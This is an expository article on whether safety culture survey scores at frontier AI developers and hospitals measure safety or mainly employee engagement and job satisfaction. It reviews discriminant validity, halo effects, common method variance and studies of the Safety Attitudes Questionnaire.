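# Does a safety culture score measure safety? Separating it from employee engagement and belief in the mission at frontier AI developers

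## Safety culture, employee engagement and the problem of telling them apart

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed or profit. Hospitals, airlines and factories try to measure it with questionnaires. Employees mark how far they agree with statements like "Management takes safety seriously here", and the average becomes the organization's score. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can use the same method. A known weakness is that employees are judging their employer, and people who like their employer tend to judge it favorably on most things.

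Suppose two teams at an AI company each average 4.4 out of 5 on such a survey. Team A held back a model twice last year because a test for dangerous capabilities gave ambiguous results, and its lead told a vice-president in person that the launch would be late. Its members complain about the hours, and two of them are interviewing elsewhere. They agree that safety comes first because they have seen the team put it first. Team B has never stopped anything. Its members love the company, admire the founders and expect their work to cure diseases, so it seems obvious to them that such good people with such an important purpose would put safety first. They may be right, but their belief has not been tested. A board member who saw only the scores could not tell the two teams apart.

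### What a survey might be picking up

Psychologists have names for the things that could produce a score of 4.4. Each is a *construct*, a quality that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from people's answers. The sample items here are invented but follow the usual style of such questionnaires.

| Construct | Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | The shared values and habits that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals | "When a safety check and a launch date collide here, people expect the date to move." |
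| Safety climate | What staff perceive, at a given time, about the priority of safety in their workplace | "At the moment, my manager would back me if I held up work over a safety concern." |
| General workplace climate | Staff perceptions of the organization overall, such as support, communication and fairness, with no reference to safety | "People here hear about decisions that affect them." |
| Employee engagement | The energy, dedication and absorption that people bring to their work | "I often get so caught up in my work that I forget the time." |
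| Job satisfaction | How favourably people judge their own job | "All things considered, I like my job." |
| Mission enthusiasm | Belief in the organization's stated purpose and willingness to work for it | "I would take on a harder job here if it helped the company reach its goal." |

Most "safety culture" surveys measure safety climate, meaning employees' current perceptions, and can only hint at the underlying habits. Nearly everyone will say yes when asked whether safety is important. Answers about what gives way when safety conflicts with a deadline are less likely to reflect general goodwill, and the industrial psychologist Dov Zohar put this relative priority at the centre of the concept of safety climate. Belief in the mission is a particular difficulty for AI companies. Where the stated purpose includes building AI safely, employees may not distinguish believing in the mission from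 believing that safety comes first.

### Two names for one thing

Researchers can define these six constructs separately, but the people who fill in the survey may not distinguish between them. In 1927 the American psychologist Truman Lee Kelley described what is now known as the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two labels must refer to two different things. His example, according to Wikipedia, was "achievement" and "intelligence", which people treated as distinct although the evidence showed a large overlap.

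Workplace research has a serious problem with overlapping constructs. *Read My Lips* (Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, 2025) calls for a temporary moratorium on new constructs in industrial and organizational psychology, where the number has more than doubled since 2013 by a count it cites. Sayeedul Islam gives employee engagement as an example of the problem. Bowling and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts writing and vetting the questions. A professor sees a clear difference between a supervisor who weighs the ethics of decisions, one who holds staff to ethical standards and one who sets an ethical example, but an ordinary worker may answer all three items based on whether the boss is a decent person.

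*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other things it could be confused with. The classic statement is Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. It relies on correlation, a number that is 0 when two scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. Researchers already accepted that a test fails if it correlates too weakly with other measures of the same quality. Campbell and Fiske argued that a test can also fail by correlating too strongly with a measure of something else.

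Their textbook case is a test of "social intelligence", whose parts covered things like memory for faces and sense of humour. Three of those parts correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, but with the parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at between 0.29 and 0.48. Someone's score on one part therefore predicted their scores on the other two no better than it predicted their scores on a different test, so the results did not support treating social intelligence, at least as this test measured it, as a separate quality. A safety survey would have the same problem if its items correlated no more strongly with each other than with questions about job satisfaction.

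Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and look at all the correlations together. An AI company could measure safety climate and engagement, each once by staff survey and once by outsiders who interview the team and read its records. The two safety measurements should correlate with each other. They should do so more strongly than the surveyed safety score correlates with the outsiders' rating of engagement, a basic requirement that Campbell and Fiske found published tests frequently failed. The correlation between the two safety measurements should also be stronger than the correlation between safety and engagement on the same survey. This is much harder to achieve, and Campbell and Fiske thought failure was probably the usual case in research on individual differences. Finally, the qualities should relate to one another in the same pattern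 whichever method is used.

One of their examples shows why a single method is not enough. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64, which on its own would look like good evidence for a general attitude to authority. But when one attitude was measured by interview and the other by a checklist of descriptive traits, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08, depending on which method was used for which attitude. Even attitude to the boss, measured both ways, correlated at only −0.10. Most of the 0.64 seems to have come from using interviews to measure both attitudes. A company that measures safety and engagement only through items on the same annual staff survey has the equivalent of the interview data alone.

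### Halo and common method variance

Thorndike (1920) had already described one way this happens. The US Army asked superiors to rate officers on physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, with emphatic instructions to judge each quality independently. The ratings correlated anyway. Thorndike concluded that raters saw a person as good or inferior in general and tended "to color the judgments of the qualities by this general feeling". He called this a halo, and the *halo effect* is the tendency of an overall impression to influence separate judgements. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a textbook, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets: intelligence correlated 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Clever cadets may plausibly make better leaders, but intelligence is much less likely to be that closely related to physique.

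Ratings among schoolchildren, which Campbell and Fiske reprinted from a 1934 study, are worse. Classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive" correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, nearly as high as each rating's own reliability. When a word-association test measured the same four traits, it agreed with the classmates at 0.10 to 0.16. (The association test was a noisy instrument, which accounts for some of the gap but not for all of it.)

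In a staff survey, the halo effect comes from people's overall impression of the company. It is one source of *common method variance*, meaning correlation that arises because the same people answered both measures in the same way at the same time. Podsakoff, Lee and colleagues warned in 2003 that many researchers were not controlling for this variance effectively, and *Common Method Bias*, a 2024 review by Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, lists many sources. Some people tend to agree with any statement. Some want to look good or to be consistent with their earlier answers, and some have just had good news about a pay rise. Others assume that certain qualities go together, and employees can easily assume that a good company is also a careful one.

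The review reports that, across seven meta-analyses, the method of measurement accounted for about 24% of the variation in answers, the quality under study for 41% and random error for 33%. Its other comparison is more relevant to staff surveys. When one person rates two favourable qualities, the ratings correlate on average 1.65 times as strongly as when a different person rates each one, with most of the ratios between 1.09 and 2.18. Separating the two measurements in time has a smaller effect, as answers given on one occasion correlate about 1.21 times as strongly as answers given on separate occasions.

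This 1.65 may not all be bias. Engagement and satisfaction are partly private, so a colleague rating yours has worse information than you do, and we would expect some drop in the correlation even without a halo effect. Podsakoff and colleagues count Bozionelos and Simmering's article *Methodological Threat or Myth?* among the work that finds the danger of shared-method bias exaggerated, and they concede that shared method can also shrink a correlation or leave it unchanged. The width of the range is probably the most useful part of the finding, because it means nobody can tell from one survey how much of its overlap comes from the method.

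### Four explanations for a high correlation

If an AI developer's safety scores and engagement scores rise and fall together, the pattern could have four distinct explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

*Shared items.* The two questionnaires partly overlap. If "My manager listens when I raise a concern" appears in the engagement survey and a similar item appears in the safety survey, the scores have to correlate, whatever is happening in the company. This explanation is the easiest to check, because someone only has to compare the two forms, remove the overlapping questions and recompute the correlation.

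*Halo or response style* means that the questions differ, but people answer them all from a general feeling about the company or a habit of ticking the right-hand boxes. This is the explanation that worries people about Team B. Reading the forms will not reveal it, but evidence from another source might, such as records, outside observers or a different group of respondents.

A *common cause* can produce both engagement and a strong safety culture. A good manager explains decisions, gives people interesting work and backs them when they want to stop a launch, so her team is both engaged and careful. Here both scores can be accurate. The correlation between them reflects a real effect of management, and removing it as contamination would discard some of the real safety signal.

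Safety culture and employee engagement may be related because one causes the other. People may like their jobs more because the company fixes the hazards they report. Or engagement may come first, with absorbed employees reading the test logs more carefully. Researchers cannot tell from a survey taken on a single day which causes which, and they have trouble distinguishing either possibility from a common cause.

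Whether to believe the safety score depends on why it correlates with engagement. If the two measures share items, or if halo or response style affects the answers, part of the safety score reflects something other than safety, and a company could raise it by offering better perks. If the two have a common cause, or one affects the other, the safety score may be sound however high the correlation. The correlation coefficient alone cannot distinguish these four explanations.

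### Reliability and the correction for noise

Even the size of the correlation needs some care, because random error hides part of it. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error, from 0 to 1. People misread a question, click in a hurry or take a word in an unusual sense, and each slip blurs the score a little. When two blurred scores are compared, the correlation comes out lower than the one between the qualities underneath. The standard correction divides by the blur:

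corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

In an invented example, the safety score and the engagement score correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.85. The square root of the product of those reliabilities is about 0.80, and the two scores could not correlate much above that even if they measured exactly the same thing. Dividing 0.60 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of about 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the correction raises the overlap from 36% to about 56%.

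That may still be too low. In *The problem of empirical redundancy of constructs in organizational research*, Le, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) point out that an observed correlation of 0.60 can conceal a true correlation at or near 1.00. Researchers usually estimate a scale's reliability from how well its items agree in one sitting, but a bad mood that day affects all the answers and makes the scale look more reliable than it is. To correct for such passing states and for the quirks of particular questionnaires, Le and colleagues surveyed 292 employees on two occasions. After correction for both, job satisfaction and organizational commitment, which textbooks treat as separate constructs, correlated at 0.91. Both also related similarly to employees' general tendency to feel positive or negative. Le and colleagues concluded that the two constructs may be empirically indistinguishable, however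 clear the distinction is in theory.

If a similar exercise cut the invented reliabilities to 0.65 and 0.75, the corrected figure would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. The method treats any change between the two occasions as error, which is reasonable for a quality that should hold steady for weeks. But safety climate is by definition what staff perceive at a given time. If the score dropped because the company overruled a safety team between the two surveys, the method would treat as error a change the survey is meant to detect.

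Correcting for common method variance usually lowers the correlation instead. Dividing the corrected 0.75 by Podsakoff and colleagues' average ratio of 1.65 gives roughly 0.45, and the ends of their range give 0.34 and 0.69. This calculation is crude because nobody has established the ratio for safety and engagement surveys. Even so, an observed 0.60 could reflect either two clearly different constructs or something close to one construct under two names, depending on the correction used.

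Researchers also look at the answers item by item. Factor analysis is a statistical method that searches for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and attributes each group to an underlying dimension, a *factor*. Often one *general factor* raises or lowers the answers to all the items at once. The variance left in the safety score after removing the general factor is its *safety-specific variance*, and there are tests that isolate it. But Bowling and colleagues note that an early analysis may well sort old and new items into two factors, only for later work to find the constructs largely redundant, sometimes because the first study left out an important competing construct. Removing the general factor also does not show which of the four explanations is right, because that factor could be halo or the real effect of good management.

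### Why AI developers depend on these correlations

A factory can check its safety score against injuries. Sites with high scores should have fewer injuries over the next few years, and if they don't, the survey has a problem that no statistical argument can fix. AI developers can't make this comparison for the outcomes people fear most, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and catastrophes are, hopefully, too rare to supply the data. Developers can count smaller incidents, but the count depends on staff noticing and reporting them, which a good safety culture encourages, so the more careful company may well have the longer incident log.

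Organizational conditions still matter to safety, which is the reason to survey them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that in disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the hazards were known beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting on them. It finds the same preconditions across the technology industry, including permanent rush work and cultures of "no bad news". The paper is dismissive of talk of AI apocalypse, but its objection to risk-reduction rituals also applies to frontier AI developers. These are practices, such as model audits and documentation, that companies adopt without asking how they lead to safe outcomes. A safety culture survey that nobody has checked against outside evidence would be another such ritual.

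Without outcomes to check against, much of the evidence that a safety score measures safety has to come from its correlations with other measures. Had the company also surveyed engagement, Team A might have scored 4.4 on safety and 3.1 on engagement, and it would be hard to attribute its safety score to affection for the employer. Team B, with 4.4 and 4.8, would remain ambiguous, since a well-run team and an uncritically enthusiastic one can both produce those scores. Distinguishing them would require a second source, such as a record of the occasions when the team had a reason to stop and what it did. No published study seems to have done this with the staff of an AI developer. Hospitals have been surveying their employees about safety and about their jobs for much longer, sometimes on the same form.

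## A hospital safety questionnaire that includes job satisfaction

Hospital researchers most often use the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) to measure how staff see patient safety. Staff rate statements such as "Medical errors are handled appropriately in this clinical area" and, six statements later, "I like my job". The designers included both on purpose.

### From cockpit crews to hospital wards

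The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) grew out of an aviation survey. Researchers had found that most airline accidents came from breakdowns in how a crew worked together, such as a failure to speak up, so they wrote the Flight Management Attitudes Questionnaire to measure crew members' attitudes to teamwork. In *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006) describe how it was adapted first for intensive care units and then into the SAQ. They kept the quarter of the flight items that worked in medicine and wrote more than a hundred new ones on four themes: safety climate, teamwork, recognition of stress and organizational climate.

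Job satisfaction was not one of the four. It emerged from the pilot data, where answers about organizational climate kept separating into three groups: perceptions of management, working conditions and job satisfaction. Sexton and colleagues kept all three because they thought organizational climate plays a decisive role in whether an organization manages its risks well. They also drew on an established framework for analysing clinical risk that lists morale next to safety climate among the influences on medical practice. So they included job satisfaction because they thought morale affects safety, which is a different claim from saying that liking your job is a kind of safety.

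The result was six subscales with 30 core statements.

| Subscale | What it covers | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork climate (6) | Quality of collaboration among staff | "Nurse input is well received in this clinical area" |
| Safety climate (7) | Perceived commitment of the organization to safety | "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient" |
| Job satisfaction (5) | Positive feeling about the work | "This is a good place to work" |
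| Perceptions of management (4) | Approval of what managers do | "Hospital management supports my daily efforts" |
| Working conditions (4) | Quality of the environment and support | "This hospital does a good job of training new personnel" |
| Stress recognition (4) | Awareness that stress and fatigue impair one's own work | "I am less effective at work when fatigued" |

Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". *Predictive analysis of the relationship between nurses' attitudes toward patient safety* (2025) explains how each subscale is scored. Researchers reverse the scores for negatively worded statements, average the answers, subtract 1 and multiply by 25. This gives a score from 0 to 100, so the average of 4.4 for both Team A and Team B would become 85. Sexton and colleagues regard one person's answers as an opinion and the average across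 a ward or clinic as its climate. Looking at wards separately is useful because their answers can differ widely. Among 10,843 respondents in 203 clinical areas, about one in five found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from none in some areas to half in others.

### One factor behind five subscales

In a study of nurses at a trauma centre, Jennifer Taylor found that each 10-point rise in stress recognition, a subscale of the SAQ, was associated with three times the odds of a nurse injury. She could not explain the result, since the subscale is supposed to measure a healthy awareness of one's limits. Perhaps the hospital had taught nurses to take stress seriously, and they reported more injuries as a result. Or perhaps nurses misread the statements and reported how stressed they were. *A dissonant scale* (Taylor and Pandian, 2013) then examined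 whether the subscale belonged with the others.

Taylor and Pandian found two published studies that gave the correlations among all six subscales for a whole sample. One was Taylor's own, with 902 respondents. The other was *Organisational culture* (Speroff, Nwosu and colleagues, 2010), which surveyed 1,406 staff in 40 American hospitals. Taylor and Pandian compared the two tables and then ran a factor analysis on each, using only the variation that the subscales shared. A *loading* is the correlation between a subscale and the underlying factor.

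| Subscale | Correlation with safety climate: Speroff and colleagues | Correlation with safety climate: Taylor | Loading on the single factor: Speroff and colleagues | Loading on the single factor: Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork climate | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.865 | 0.818 |
| Safety climate | – | – | 0.862 | 0.815 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.861 | 0.777 |
| Working conditions | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.805 | 0.716 |
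| Perceptions of management | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.805 | 0.770 |
| Stress recognition | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.188 | −0.032 |

Taylor and Pandian report correlations of 0.53 to 0.76 among the first five subscales, although their table also shows a correlation of 0.80 between teamwork and safety climate. Stress recognition's correlations with those five ranged from −0.17 to 0.03. In both samples, one factor explained virtually all the variation that the subscales shared, but at least 96% of the variation in stress recognition was unrelated to the other subscales. Taylor and Pandian concluded that stress recognition is not part of safety climate and that hospitals should leave it out of any overall score. Speroff and colleagues had already drawn the same conclusion from their own data.

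The paper focuses on the subscale that did not fit, but the ones that did are more important here. If a single factor is all that links two subscales, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For safety climate and job satisfaction in the larger sample, that product is 0.862 × 0.861, or 0.74, and the observed correlation was 0.75. In Taylor's sample the product is 0.63 and the observed correlation 0.64. The two subscales are therefore related almost exactly as closely as the single factor predicts. Teamwork and safety climate correlate a little more than it predicts, by about 0.05 in one sample and 0.06 in the other.

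Taylor and Pandian call the common factor safety climate. "General opinion of the workplace" would fit the numbers equally well, since job satisfaction loads on the factor about as strongly as safety climate does (0.861 against 0.862 in the larger sample). The analyst has to name the dimension that a factor analysis finds, and safety is the natural choice for a form titled "Safety Attitudes".

"Virtually all" refers only to the variation that the subscales share, though, and each subscale also has variation of its own. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 74% of the variation in safety climate scores in one sample and 66% in the other. The remaining 26% or 34% contains both random error and whatever is specific to safety. Neither sample comes with a reliability figure for the subscale, but *Assessing the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ), German language version* (Zimmermann,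 Küng and colleagues, 2013) reports 0.75 among Swiss hospital staff, and *Hospital safety culture in Australia* (2025) reports 0.89 among Australian veterinary workers. At those reliabilities, random error would make up between 11% and 25% of the variation, leaving between 1% and 23% specific to safety. This estimate is rough because the reliabilities come from other samples, and the range is too wide to settle how much of the score is specific to safety.

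The separate stress recognition subscale also helps narrow down the explanations for the overlap. The same people rated its statements on the same page and the same five-point scale as the others. If they had simply agreed with everything, their stress recognition scores would have risen with the rest. They didn't, so a habit of agreeing can't be the main source of the high correlations. A halo effect, in which liking the hospital raises people's ratings of everything about it, could still be. The stress statements are about the respondent ("I am less effective..."), while nearly all the others are about the workplace, and someone who likes the hospital has no reason to deny that fatigue affects her. The staff evidently distinguished between themselves and their workplace, but it is much less clear whether they distinguished between a safe workplace and a pleasant one.

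### Studies that find six factors

Several studies support the six-part structure and may appear to refute the single factor. They use *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which researchers specify in advance which statements belong to which factor, then check how closely that model reproduces the answers. The CFI, a common index of fit, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually accept 0.90 or more.

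Sexton and colleagues reached 0.90 after dropping ten of 40 statements, and in their pilot work solutions with two to five factors had been less robust than six. On another index, the fit across clinical areas missed the cut-off they had set, which they acknowledge. Later results are mostly similar or better:

- Zimmermann and colleagues obtained 0.94 in two Swiss university hospitals, and an open-ended search for a better structure found none.
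- *Validation study of the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ) in public hospitals* reports 0.93 from 27 hospitals in the Chinese province of Heilongjiang.
- *Measuring Patient Safety Climate in Acute Stroke Therapy* reports 0.95 for stroke teams.
- Bekele, Berhe and colleagues (2024), in *Validation study of the Amharic version Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ)*, reached 0.92 with 611 staff in Addis Ababa, after adjusting the model to let the errors of some items correlate.
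- The Australian veterinary survey of 2025 found 0.93.

Not every study reaches that level. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of safety attitudes of hospitals and the effects of demographic factors*, report only that their indices exceeded 0.8. The version for out-of-hours primary care has done worse. *The safety attitudes questionnaire – ambulatory version*, a study of Slovenian staff, found five different factors and a close relationship between perceptions of management, job satisfaction and safety climate. *The safety attitudes questionnaire for out-of-hours service in primary healthcare*, a Croatian study by Mesarić, Šimić and colleagues (2020), found that statements on safety climate, job satisfaction and management formed a single factor, which it called organization climate. The Croatian sample was small (185 people), and out-of-hours general practice is very different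 from work on a hospital ward.

The six-factor model usually fits hospital data, but it allows the factors to correlate with one another to any degree. A good fit means that answers to the five satisfaction statements correlate more strongly with one another than with the safety statements, which is unsurprising when "I am proud to work in this clinical area" sits next to "This is a good place to work". The model can therefore fit well even if the two subscales correlate at 0.75 and one broad factor lies behind both. Taylor and Pandian analysed six subscale averages, which can show how the subscales relate but not how the individual statements group.

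The overlap varies. Among the stroke teams, safety climate correlated with job satisfaction at 0.55, noticeably lower than in the American samples, and with teamwork at 0.73. Sexton and colleagues found that the six factors generally overlap less between clinical areas than between individuals. Safety climate and job satisfaction correlated at 0.76 between individuals in the same area and at 0.67 between areas. Job satisfaction and perceptions of management were an exception, correlating at 0.82 between individuals and 0.93 between areas. The general drop is what we'd expect if some of the overlap came from personal mood, which partly cancels out when a ward's answers are averaged. The pooled individual figures in Taylor and Pandian therefore probably overstate the problem for a hospital that only compares wards, though 0.67 is still high.

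### A gap of 0.044

One way to show that the safety subscale is distinct would be to compare it with another measure of safety. Zimmermann and colleagues came close to this. They gave the German-language SAQ to 406 nurses and doctors, of whom 319 replied. In the Basel hospital, 154 staff also received the Safety Organizing Scale, which has nine items on how far nurses and their colleagues engage in safe practices on their unit.

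Safety climate correlated with this scale at 0.619. Job satisfaction correlated with it at 0.575. Perceptions of management came in at 0.591, teamwork at 0.579 and working conditions at 0.554, while stress recognition was again near zero at 0.017. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.56 to 0.72, which does not match the results section.)

The safety subscale correlates more strongly with safe practices, as it should, but only by 0.044 over a subscale whose statements never mention safety. With 154 people, a correlation of 0.62 has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. If the two subscales correlate with each other roughly as they did in the American samples, a gap this large would occur by chance in roughly one sample in three, even if both were equally related to safe practices.

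Correcting for noise in the subscales doesn't make their ranking reliable. Using the reliabilities that Zimmermann and colleagues report for the full sample, safety climate rises to 0.71 and job satisfaction to 0.65, a slightly wider gap. But the same correction puts teamwork at 0.72 and perceptions of management at about 0.90, both above safety climate. The management figure isn't believable, because that subscale had a reliability of only 0.44 and correcting for so much noise gives unstable results. Still, it shows that the order of the five subscales is weak evidence.

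The same people received the Safety Organizing Scale and the SAQ together, so a general opinion of the ward could have raised all five correlations. The researchers also hypothesized that the SAQ subscales would correlate moderately to strongly with the Safety Organizing Scale. They therefore counted the 0.575 correlation for job satisfaction as a success, although it could equally count as a failure by Campbell and Fiske's standard. The case for a distinct safety subscale would be much stronger if they had predicted and found correlations of 0.6 for safety climate and 0.3 for job satisfaction.

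Before the Swiss survey, 16 nursing experts and doctors rated how relevant each statement was to patient safety climate. Two of the five job satisfaction statements scored below the cut-off of 0.75: "Working in this hospital is like being part of a large family" (0.69) and "I am proud to work at this hospital" (0.73). "I like my job" scored exactly 0.75. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the two statements because they were close to the cut-off, and attributed the low ratings to cultural differences that a better translation might fix. Translation may be part of the explanation, but a simpler reading is that about three in ten of the experts did not think pride in the hospital was relevant to patient safety.

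### Satisfied staff as part of a safe ward

Defenders of the questionnaire can reply that its subscales are supposed to be related. Bekele and colleagues count the positive correlations among five of them as evidence for the instrument, since the scales "all evaluate similar safety climate elements". Staff who are proud of their ward may stay longer, know the routines better and make the effort to report problems, and a ward where everybody is miserable is probably unsafe for patients.

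The argument about correlations is weak because the subscales are sections of one form. The argument about wards is stronger, and some evidence on outcomes supports it. Taylor's earlier study found that higher scores on SAQ subscales were associated with fewer injuries to nurses and patients. Sexton and colleagues mention that the Michigan intensive care units with the highest scores later had the lowest rates of bloodstream infection, although their source is a personal communication. Deilkås and Hofoss (2008), in *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ)*, called the SAQ the only safety culture instrument whose results correlate with patient outcomes.

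Links to outcomes would separate safety climate from job satisfaction only if the safety climate subscale predicted harm better than job satisfaction did, and there is little sign of that so far. A review of primary care, *Application of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) in primary care*, describes a study in which staff reported fewer medication errors where scores were higher for safety climate, but also for job satisfaction, teamwork, working conditions and perceptions of management. Another study in the review found more reported events where safety culture was strong. Both counts depend on staff reporting, so neither result is easy to interpret.

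If the defenders are right that satisfaction helps to make a ward safe, that would justify including it in a broad index of ward conditions, the way a doctor's risk score for heart disease includes smoking along with age and blood pressure. The risk score falls when a patient quits smoking, but that fall isn't a direct observation of the arteries. Similarly, the index records conditions that are supposed to lead to safety, so it can't also be the evidence that safety followed. Adding satisfaction to the total assumes that satisfaction improves safety, which is the link that needs to be tested.

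Suppose a hospital averages the five subscales that correlate with one another. Over a year, a ward gets a popular new manager and better shifts, and its job satisfaction score rises by 25 points, which is one step on the five-point scale. Staff also become more reluctant to discuss errors, and the safety climate score falls by 10. If the other three subscales don't change, the overall score rises by 3 points. A board that read it as a safety score would think safety had improved.

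Careful users of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) report its subscales separately, so that job satisfaction isn't counted as safety culture. Sexton's group has done so from the beginning, according to *Simulation-based training improves patient safety climate in acute stroke care (STREAM)*. But people tend to call everything on the questionnaire safety culture. Bekele and colleagues, for example, write that higher SAQ scores reflect higher levels of safety culture, and job satisfaction is one of the six dimensions. Norway goes further than separate reporting. Its hospitals run a joint staff survey that borrows from the SAQ and other questionnaires, but their national indicators of patient safety culture use only two of the factors, teamwork climate and safety climate, according to *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (2026).

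Leaving out job satisfaction makes the index a better measure of safety, but the safety subscale still overlaps with job satisfaction. Their scores were positively correlated in every sample above. This may be partly due to the wording of the items. "I receive appropriate feedback about my performance" counts towards safety climate but would fit just as well in an engagement survey, and "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient" can be answered as an overall judgment of the hospital.

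None of the seven safety climate statements describes a conflict between safety and something else. The closest statement on the questionnaire is in the management subscale: "Management does not knowingly compromise the safety of patients". In the Swiss study, Zimmermann and colleagues dropped it as unclear because experts gave it a relevance of 0.35, 13% of staff marked it "not applicable" to their unit, and the other answers bunched at the two extremes. The wording is part of the problem, since respondents have to agree with a negative statement to give a favorable answer. The study kept "I am proud to work at this hospital" but lost the statement closest to measuring what gives way under pressure.

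An AI developer that adapted the form would face the same problems, and answers to the form's statement about pride would also reflect belief in the mission. Job satisfaction is only a rough proxy for engagement, which has its own questionnaires. Some hospitals have given staff one of these alongside the safety questions.

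## Hospital staff measured on engagement and safety climate at the same time

Measuring engagement on a separate scale removes one source of overlap with safety climate, because items like "I like my job" no longer count toward the safety score. For *The effect of hospital safety climate on nurses' turnover intention* (2026), Yang, Zhuang and colleagues surveyed 8,236 nurses in Guangdong, China, between April and June 2025. Their single online survey had separate scales for safety climate, work engagement and *turnover intention*, meaning how inclined the nurses were to leave their job.

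### Three questionnaires in one sitting

The safety climate scale has 21 statements on five themes, which are management support, absence of job hindrances, feedback and training, cleanliness and orderliness, and minimal conflict with good communication. It measures how safe staff think their work environment is, including how well it protects the nurses themselves from dangers such as infection. The engagement scale has 15 statements, which nurses rate from "never" to "always", and six more questions cover turnover intention. The average safety score was 4.36 out of 5, close to the 4.4 of the two imaginary AI teams.

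Yang and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.972 for safety climate, 0.967 for engagement and 0.909 for turnover intention. Because there is so little random error, the standard correction for it changes the correlations only slightly.

| Pair of scores | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate and engagement | 0.549 | 0.57 |
| Safety climate and turnover intention | −0.324 | −0.34 |
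| Engagement and turnover intention | −0.400 | −0.43 |

The nurses' safety climate and engagement scores therefore share about 30% of their variation, or 32% after correction. In the two American samples that Taylor and Pandian analysed, safety climate and job satisfaction shared 41% and 56%. The nurses' scores overlap less, but the comparison is loose because the countries, scales and constructs differ.

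The reliabilities look suspiciously high. Yang and colleagues estimated them from how well the statements agree in one sitting. For 21 statements to reach 0.972, pairs of statements must correlate at about 0.62 on average, which is high for a list that covers both tidiness and conflict. Some of the agreement probably comes from a general opinion of the hospital, or from nurses giving every statement the same answer. A repeat survey like Le and colleagues' would probably give lower reliabilities, and if both were 0.70, the corrected correlation would rise to 0.78. Correcting for the shared method would lower it.

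The correlations among the parts of the two scales are better evidence that the nurses distinguished between safety and engagement. The five safety themes correlate with one another at between 0.69 and 0.86, and the three parts of engagement at between 0.82 and 0.89. No safety theme correlates with any part of engagement above 0.53. The nurses' scales comfortably pass this comparison, which the "social intelligence" test that Campbell and Fiske criticized failed. But the comparison is easier to pass here because nurses rated the safety statements by agreement and the engagement statements by frequency, and sharing a response format would on its own make answers within each block more alike.

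Yang and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on all 42 statements together. The first factor explained 47% of the variation, the second 13%, the third 8% and the fourth less than 3%. The number of sizeable factors matches the number of questionnaires, but the first factor is much the largest, which suggests that a broad opinion runs through all the answers. The 47% exaggerates this, because this type of analysis gives the first factor as much of the variation as it can. Yang and colleagues judged the bias acceptable because the figure was below 50%, although it exceeded the 40% they also mention as a threshold. Neither threshold can distinguish a halo effect from a good ward that makes staff both safe and engaged. One model fitted to all three questionnaires at once fit poorly, so their data do not show that the three constructs separate cleanly.

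### What goes with wanting to leave

If the two scales measure different things, they should differ in what they predict. Engagement is more closely related to turnover intention than safety climate is, and the sample of over 8,000 nurses is large enough that chance does not explain the gap. The three published correlations imply that engagement alone accounts for 16% of the variation in turnover intention, safety climate alone for 10.5%, and the two together for 17.6%. Once a nurse's engagement is known, her safety climate score therefore adds very little information about whether she plans to leave.

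Yang and colleagues interpret this as a safe workplace being a resource that makes nurses more engaged, which in turn makes them more likely to stay. They estimate that about 54% of the effect of safety climate runs through engagement. (Their table gives a direct effect of −0.190 and an indirect effect of −0.175, which do not add up to the total of −0.411. The correlations imply −0.175 on a standardized scale, so the table probably mixes two scales and the percentage is about right.) A general feeling about the hospital that influenced all three sets of answers would produce the same numbers. So would a heavy workload or violence from patients, which could make a ward feel less safe, wear nurses out and lead them to look for other jobs. Around 31% of the nurses had experienced workplace violence in the past year, and the analysis did not adjust for it.

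A job-related outcome was more closely associated with the engagement scale than with the safety scale, as expected if the two scales are distinct. The survey did not include a safety outcome, which the safety scale should predict better than the engagement scale does.

### Separate surveys, same staff

The nurses answered all the questions at once, which may have inflated the correlation of 0.549. *Associations between safety culture and employee engagement over time* (Daugherty Biddison, Paine and colleagues, 2015) used safety culture and engagement surveys that an American academic health system had collected independently. The surveys covered more than 50 inpatient units over three periods, with over 2,000 respondents in each period. Engagement correlated with four parts of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire at between 0.43 and 0.69. The nurses' figure is near the middle of that range,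 so using separate surveys did not obviously reduce the overlap. We would expect this from Podsakoff and colleagues' review, which found that separating measurements in time lowers correlations much less than changing the person who answers.

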